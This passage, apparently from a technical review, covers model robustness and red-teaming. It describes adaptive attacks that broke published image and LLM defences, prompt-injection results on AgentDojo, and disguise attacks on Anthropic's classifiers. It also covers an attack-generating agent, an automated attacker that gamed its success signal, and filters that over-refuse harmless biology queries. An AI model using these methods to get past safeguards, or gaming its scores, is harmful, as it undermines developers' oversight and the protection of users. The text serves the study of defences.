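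*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) reports that both methods help models cope with a wider range of corruptions, but that training on specific corruptions does not carry over to unseen ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe an experiment in which training on one type of blur was not enough for other types, and training on several could slightly lower performance. Augmentation works best when engineers can guess what will change. On the tumour slides, strong augmentation greatly reduced the differences between models at the new hospital but did not eliminate them.

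Broad pretraining relies less on guessing. Engineers train a large model on a huge, varied dataset, freeze its parameters, and then train a small classifier on its outputs using labelled examples of the task. With this procedure, DINOv3 reached 79.0% accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds, compared with 66.4% for its predecessor.

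If engineers fine-tune the whole model instead of freezing it, they can lose part of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. Pretraining also has to suit the task. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on ImageNet put wildlife models on a different line from models trained from scratch, but it only moved satellite models along the same line. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from overhead.

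Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large pretrained models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image changes, such as JPEG compression and brightness adjustments. They found that the models were generally not robust to these changes, which also lowered accuracy on tasks that used the models' outputs. They propose further fine-tuning, which they report improves robustness without making the models less useful.

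A model's size and ordinary accuracy also don't determine how well it handles corrupted pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) divides each model's errors on such pictures by those of Gemma-3-12B. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B made 56% to 71% as many errors as Gemma, depending on the kind of corruption. InternVL3.5-4B made about as many as Gemma or slightly more in most categories, although it had similar accuracy on undamaged pictures.

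Some apparent gains from pretraining may come from earlier exposure to material similar to the test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that pretraining on labelled ImageNet pictures can leak information about supposedly new conditions, as can choosing between models by their test results. Whether a model was trained on foggy pictures hardly matters to a user who needs it to work in fog, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to predict how the model will handle conditions absent from its training data.

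Special training methods have worked less well. Koh and colleagues tried three. Two encourage a model to treat data from different hospitals or cameras alike, and the third concentrates on the group the model handles worst. On most of the datasets, none clearly improved on ordinary training, and some did much worse. The exception was the toxic comments dataset, where concentrating on the worst group raised accuracy for that group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

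### Test-time adaptation

A model can also adjust while in use, without new labels. Many networks rescale the values inside each layer using averages recorded during training. Fog lowers the contrast of every picture, so those averages no longer match the values inside the network. A simple form of test-time adaptation recomputes the averages from a batch of new pictures and uses them to classify those pictures.

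*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that ImageNet-C understates robustness in many applications because it gives a model no prior knowledge of the corruption in each picture and no chance to adjust to it, even if the same corruption has appeared many times before. The objection is fair for a roadside camera, which may spend hours in the same fog, but less so for a service that receives unrelated pictures from thousands of users.

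Recent gains on ImageNet-C can be tiny. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts CLIP by building up a representative "prototype" of each class. Average accuracy rose from 25.7% to 26.3%. Another method in its comparison, TDA, raised accuracy from 33.0% to 38.8% on pixelated pictures but lowered it from 13.0% to 9.6% on pictures with Gaussian noise. Methods that learn from a model's own guesses get little reliable information when most of those guesses are wrong.

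Adaptation can also correct for the wrong thing. If a wildlife camera photographs only zebras for a day, the averages inside the network change even though the camera hasn't. Anyone who can send the system many inputs can also influence how it adapts, which gives an attacker a way to change the model after training.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can set unfamiliar inputs aside for a person or a simpler backup. A detector scores each input by, for example, the model's highest class probability or the distance between the input's internal features and those of the training examples. Engineers then choose a threshold that lets through, say, 95% of familiar inputs.

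If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs will then be unfamiliar.

Models can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that used DINOv3 and learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly labelled 91.1% of a set of artworks and other renditions, so a detector that rejected them all would mostly have discarded correct answers. A detector would probably accept most ImageNetV2 pictures, because they come from the same source as the original ImageNet pictures and look much like them, yet models make many more errors on them. Under concept drift, the inputs may not change at all, in which case a detector that examines only inputs would miss the drift.

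### Small changes to easy questions

Outsiders seldom know exactly what data a current language model was trained on, so they cannot easily tell which conditions are new to it. They can still reword a question slightly and check whether the model answers every version correctly.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. The tasks include counting mugs in a picture, following a drawn arrow and reversing a string of letters. Questions within a family differ in details such as names, word order or layout, and the correct answer may differ too. At least three of four people had to solve the original question without tools.

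The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One wrong answer in six already lowers this to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

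| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models, shown in the first five rows, were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Some decline is inevitable when all 16 answers must be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

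Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the rest came from questions it sometimes answered correctly. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing closely related ones, so a missing skill is not the main explanation. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed.

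Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

These scores don't predict error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong at least once. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on one try. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers.

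### Robustness to shift and robustness to attack

Robustness to natural shifts and robustness to attacks overlap only partly. CLIP performs unusually well under natural shifts, but the ordinary CLIP model that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested had 0% accuracy under attack. This fits the simplified problem above, in which a random shift does much less harm than an aimed one.

Training a model to resist attacks sometimes also helps it handle ordinary changes to its input. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a network's answers considerably more stable under common changes to an image. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training protected against random noise as well as attacks. But Zimmerli and colleagues found that it did not help with colour shifts. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent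 Attributes?* (2019) also cites an argument that robustness to small added changes is unrelated to robustness to rotations.

Robustness to one natural change may not extend to another. Koh and colleagues cite models that were robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

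## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every image model, but a real attacker can also study a particular defence and design an attack for it. Cryptographers have planned for this since at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key.

An organisation can quickly replace a stolen key but can seldom replace a whole design, and attackers often learn designs from publications or by patient probing. Most defences for machine-learning models have no key, so they have no secret left once an attacker knows the design.

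Knowing the defence can make an attacker much more effective. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks chosen for their effect on a model alone with attacks chosen for their effect on the model and its defence together. On Google's Gemma 3, the risk score that remained after the defence was 0.57 for attacks chosen against the model alone and 0.87 for those chosen against both. On Qwen 3.8 it was about 0.04 for both kinds of attack, so with some combinations of model and defence, knowing the defence helps the attacker little.

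### How a defence can hide a weakness

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the loss, and a defence can make that gradient useless without correcting any of the model's errors. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. The scores then move in tiny jumps, so the gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them. A gradient attack fails completely and the network appears robust, but nearly every altered picture that fooled the original network still fools this one. An attacker can find such pictures by measuring how the scores respond to slightly larger changes to the picture.

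Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which real defences obscure the gradients that attackers use. Some include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others alter the input at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. A third group passes the input through a network many times, which makes the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large.

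Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which were claimed, but not proven, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model each defence's paper had chosen. Four of the seven had been designed for CIFAR-10, and their accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues was still 47% accurate under attack, about what they had reported.

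Five test results are warning signs of a hidden gradient. The first is a white-box attack doing worse than a black-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. The second is a single-step attack beating one with many steps, and the third is a larger perturbation budget bringing no more success. The fourth is accuracy staying above zero when the perturbation has no limit, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. The fifth is random guessing finding errors that a gradient attack misses. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the signs don't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had cautioned.

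### Defences that had passed their authors' own adaptive tests

In 2017, two researchers evaded all ten detectors they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Hardly any researchers who proposed defences ran adaptive tests then. About a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, so Tramèr and colleagues examined whether the newer defences were better. They chose thirteen from leading conferences and circumvented them all.

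One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network (the top tenth in the version Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the picture alters which values are largest, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is accurate only within a tiny region. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near each picture, accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. This is probably because the attack used during training had also failed to find the model's errors, so the model never learned to correct them.

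Another defence adds noise to a picture and raises an alarm if the model's scores shift too much. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It detected none of the attacks designed to produce scores like those of ordinary pictures, although it still raised some alarms on harmless pictures.

Tests of these defences had often reused an "adaptive" attack designed for an earlier defence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) likewise warns against relying on ready-made attacks without checking that they work properly.

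### Twelve defences for language models

Many researchers test defences for language models against a fixed set of old attacks, or against a generic attack program run with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this worse than how image researchers tested defences a decade earlier. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

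| Family | Defences | How they work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text marks which content to trust, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | The model learns from attacks prepared in advance |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for suspicious text |
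| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden test shows whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour |

The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce attacks, an automated search in which a language model rewrites its most promising attempts, and people. For each defence, they picked the attackers they expected to do best.

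Most of the defences failed almost completely. The trained attacker succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests against Circuit Breakers, 98% against RPO, and in every case tried against StruQ. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant reads messages and files that may contain planted instructions. The search raised that rate to 96%. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

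The next table gives more of the AgentDojo results. Each attempt pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and counts as a success if the search achieves that goal within 800 queries. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
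| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The 1% for Spotlighting comes from adding it to Meta SecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against that attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence.

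Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting adds no robustness. That fits three of the four models they tested, but attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Some of this gap may be chance, since the search ran once per attempt and its results vary a good deal. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

PIGuard is a partial exception, with 71% on Gemini. But the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, so part of the filter's apparent strength may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unskilled attackers.

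The MELON defence stopped more attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

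### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions but didn't know which defence was present, or whether there was one. They beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%.

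That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search tried once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So there is good evidence that people as a group find more weaknesses than the search, but only weak evidence that one skilled person does.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON therefore cut the success rate per submission by about 96%, but it made no difference to whether any attacker succeeded at all. The rate per submission is more relevant to a service that can suspend an account after a few failed attacks, and whether anyone succeeds is more relevant where a single success is a disaster.

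The twelve defences cannot be ranked from these results, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attackers for different defences. They also tested most defences alone, although the filters also performed poorly when combined with Meta SecAlign. Designs that fix an assistant's plan before it reads any outside content suit only some tasks. Nasr and colleagues left them out because such designs would have blocked most of their attacks automatically.

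Some newer defences have done better, though mostly in tests by their own developers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a model against an attacker that keeps learning, as adversarial training does for images. Three established attack methods succeeded 7% to 25% of the time, compared with 45% to 62% on the original model, but none was designed for this defence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, first reduced an earlier detector's catch rate to almost zero by attacking the internal signal it monitored. Their own detector follows a prompt through all the model's layers and still caught 85% of attacks designed against it. Given what happened to the thirteen image defences, that figure needs confirmation from independent researchers trying to break the detector.

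### Whether the cost of an attack matters

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that security research should measure the strength of the defence, not the limits of the attacker. A good cipher is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can manage, and a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day lacks that kind of security.

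But real attackers can't make unlimited queries, because queries cost money and a long series of suspicious ones may attract attention, as *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. It therefore compares similar attacks at the same number of queries. Image researchers can also set the size of the change to a picture, but attackers of language models can usually write whatever they like. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) proposes recording the number of queries, the elapsed time and the amount of computation separately, because an attack that uses few queries may still need a lot of computation.

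A defender can also raise the cost by revealing less. According to *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), an attacker needs about

log(1/ε) / I queries

where ε is the error the attacker will tolerate and I is the information, in bits, that each reply gives about whether the attack is working. If ε is 0.001 and each reply gives one bit, that is about 10 queries. If replies give almost no information, the number rises to roughly 1/ε, or 1,000. Hiding confidence scores and the model's visible reasoning should therefore make attacks slower, although users lose that information too.

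The defences in the AgentDojo table added too few queries to hinder an attacker much. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

### Superhuman Go programs

Experiments on the board game Go suggest that even very capable models can fail in these ways. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to beat it by luring it into forming a ring of stones, whose danger KataGo misjudges. The attacking program otherwise plays so badly that amateurs defeat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

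In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They thought Go should be an easy game to defend, because an attacker can make only legal moves and a program gives up nothing by becoming harder to beat. Their attackers could query the defended program's network but could not see its parameters.

KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and it won 92% of games. Another attacker learned an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. After KataGo's developer added examples of the newer attacks as well, another variant of the ring attack won 56% of games, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per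 move.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the defending program and the attacker took turns to train against each other. The final version of the program beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, still won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the program examined 4,096, so the training had given some protection. But the last attacker in the arms race won 42% of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

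For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the blind spot. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it. They suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which share their blind spots.

Defending a Go program against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Over repeated rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could quickly generate a much wider variety of attacks.

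### AI systems that find weaknesses

AI systems have automated a good part of the work of building adaptive attacks since 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues wrote that such attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 image defences from real research projects and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent succeeded if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half its original level.

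| Model | Real research code | Teaching exercises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of a popular software library. Hidden gradients were another obstacle, and the agents never correctly diagnosed them. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

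*Claudini* (2026) showed that an AI agent can develop better attack methods than earlier ones. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and let it write, test and improve new ones. The agent developed its best method on unrelated models, but the method still succeeded in all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Another of its methods succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests against an OpenAI model that screens requests for harmful content, compared with 48%.

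Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known ideas, and the agent did much worse without the library. The methods need white-box access, so an attacker could not use them directly on a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Still, a developer can now run a fairly strong adaptive test without hiring a specialist, and *Claudini* proposes making such a test the minimum for anyone who publishes a defence.

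Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated a weaker but more realistic attacker. They object that people helped to produce many of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which makes the tests hard to repeat. Their attacker is a language model that learns only how often each attempt succeeds and doesn't know which defence it faces. The PIGuard defence had stopped every fixed attack on an assistant using GPT-4o mini, but this attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. Because it knows so little, its success rate is better read as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

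An automated attacker can also earn high scores in ways that reveal nothing about the defence. One trained by Nasr and colleagues learned to do this by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, so the team checked every reported success by hand. Developers also need to repeat such tests when they update a model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness both rose and fell between versions, and that the changes differed by type of harm.

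## Red-team tests of safeguards against misuse

Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent wants a correct answer, unlike someone who attacks an image classifier to make it give a wrong one. The chatbot works as built when it answers correctly, and the harm comes from the user's purpose.

Misuse is harder to measure than error because testers have to decide in advance which requests are off limits and then judge how much each answer helped.

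The best-studied safeguards concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a common way to grade answers. Testers put each forbidden question to a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, and list the key facts in its answers. A language model then checks how many of those facts appear in the answer an attacker obtained. Testers usually count an attack as successful if its score is at least half that of the model without safeguards. The score doesn't show whether the facts are correct or whether a beginner could use them.

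### Layers of protection

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline prohibited requests. Developers train it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. Some also train it to reason about the rules before it answers. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, it may still answer a prohibited request that comes in an unfamiliar form.

Safety classifiers are filters that work as separate models or as probes of the main model's internal activity. They don't take instructions from the user, so they may still block a prompt that overrides refusal training.

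Access control limits who can use the strongest models or ask about the riskiest subjects. Developers also review usage afterward, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions bans on malicious users and bounties for people who report jailbreaks. A ban can stop a long series of attempts, but the user keeps any answers already received.

Sharma and colleagues compared some of these layers on a sample of prompts from their own red-teaming. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. A classifier on the prompts lowered the success rate to 2%, and adding a classifier on the answers lowered it to 0.5%. Few of the prompts succeeded even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers contained little of what they wanted.

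### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example prompts and answers for each category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, and engineers train the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, engineers can edit the list and repeat the process.

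One classifier checks the prompt. After every token the model writes, another estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody found a method that drew even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions. One report seemed to describe such a method, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

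To make a usable version, the team wrote a much longer list of harmless content and trained smaller classifiers. They tested it automatically on attacks built from techniques kept out of the training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%, while computing costs rose by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points. The 86% is the success rate against a model that already had refusal training.

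The human attackers tested a filter that was too strict to use, while the usable filter received only an automated test. Anthropic also reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses that further attacks revealed. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model answer in coded language that looks harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive.

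Such disguises also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one of these attacks and to 32.3% under another. Defenders shouldn't rely on this effect, because *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) cites newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. The exchange classifier worked better but used 50% more computing power. To reduce this, they then had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier.

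In the final system, the cheap screen is a probe. While a language model writes, it computes a long list of internal values ψ for every token, and normally discards them afterward. The probe multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products, like the linear model of cats and dogs:

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit W and b to labelled exchanges. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already done nearly all that is needed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

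The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes.

Red-teamers attacked four versions of the system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

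| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail.

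One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is an impressive result, but a single vulnerability gives little basis for comparing the systems. At the rate for separate input and output classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, one or none would happen nearly half the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed during testing. The evidence that the final system needs far less compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break than the exchange classifier.

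A bounty also attracts only some attackers. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### False positives and the safety margin

A filter that refuses 0.05% of harmless queries blocks 5,000 out of every ten million. At 0.38%, it would block 38,000. Suppose ten dangerous queries arrive along with the ten million harmless ones, and the filter, at the 0.05% rate, blocks all ten. Of the 5,010 queries it blocks, 99.8% are harmless, so a blocked query alone is a poor reason to ban a user.

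Anthropic presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where separate input and output classifiers refused only 0.073% of queries after Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt and retuned them. The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic and counts every query the filter flagged, though nearly all of those were presumably harmless.

These averages come mostly from people who never ask about chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

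Some safeguards deliberately block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's biology filter, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the filter blocks because they are close to dangerous ones. A wide margin makes it harder for attackers to pass off a dangerous request as ordinary research. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the margin covered almost all of biology, and the system sent those queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5.

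In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the filter, which cut the number of diverted biology queries by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gives two examples of why harmful and legitimate research are hard to separate. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

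Even a better classifier cannot fully separate legitimate use from misuse, because a vaccine developer and a weapon maker may send the same request. Access control can help by checking the person instead. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology filters, so the defence depends partly on the quality of those identity checks.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that combines how reliably models refuse harmful requests with how reliably they answer harmless ones, because a test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

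### Tests by outside organisations

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some systems now take more effort to break. Its trends report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

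A comparison of two models gives only a rough idea of the trend, and the Institute found very uneven progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. Developers had invested less in safeguards outside biology, and the same model could be much easier to break there. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition on attacking AI agents, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the company put into it.

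FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same tests on several companies' models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer combined them into another 500. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers tried each attack on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

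| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 for cyberattacks alone. Progress within a company could also be uneven across domains. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

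The ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures, which assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, so it depends on how long the researchers searched as well as on how strong the models are. The automated grader also missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgments, so the true counts may be higher. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, about three weeks before Anthropic narrowed its biology filter, so part of that model's perfect score in biology may have come from refusing nearly everything.

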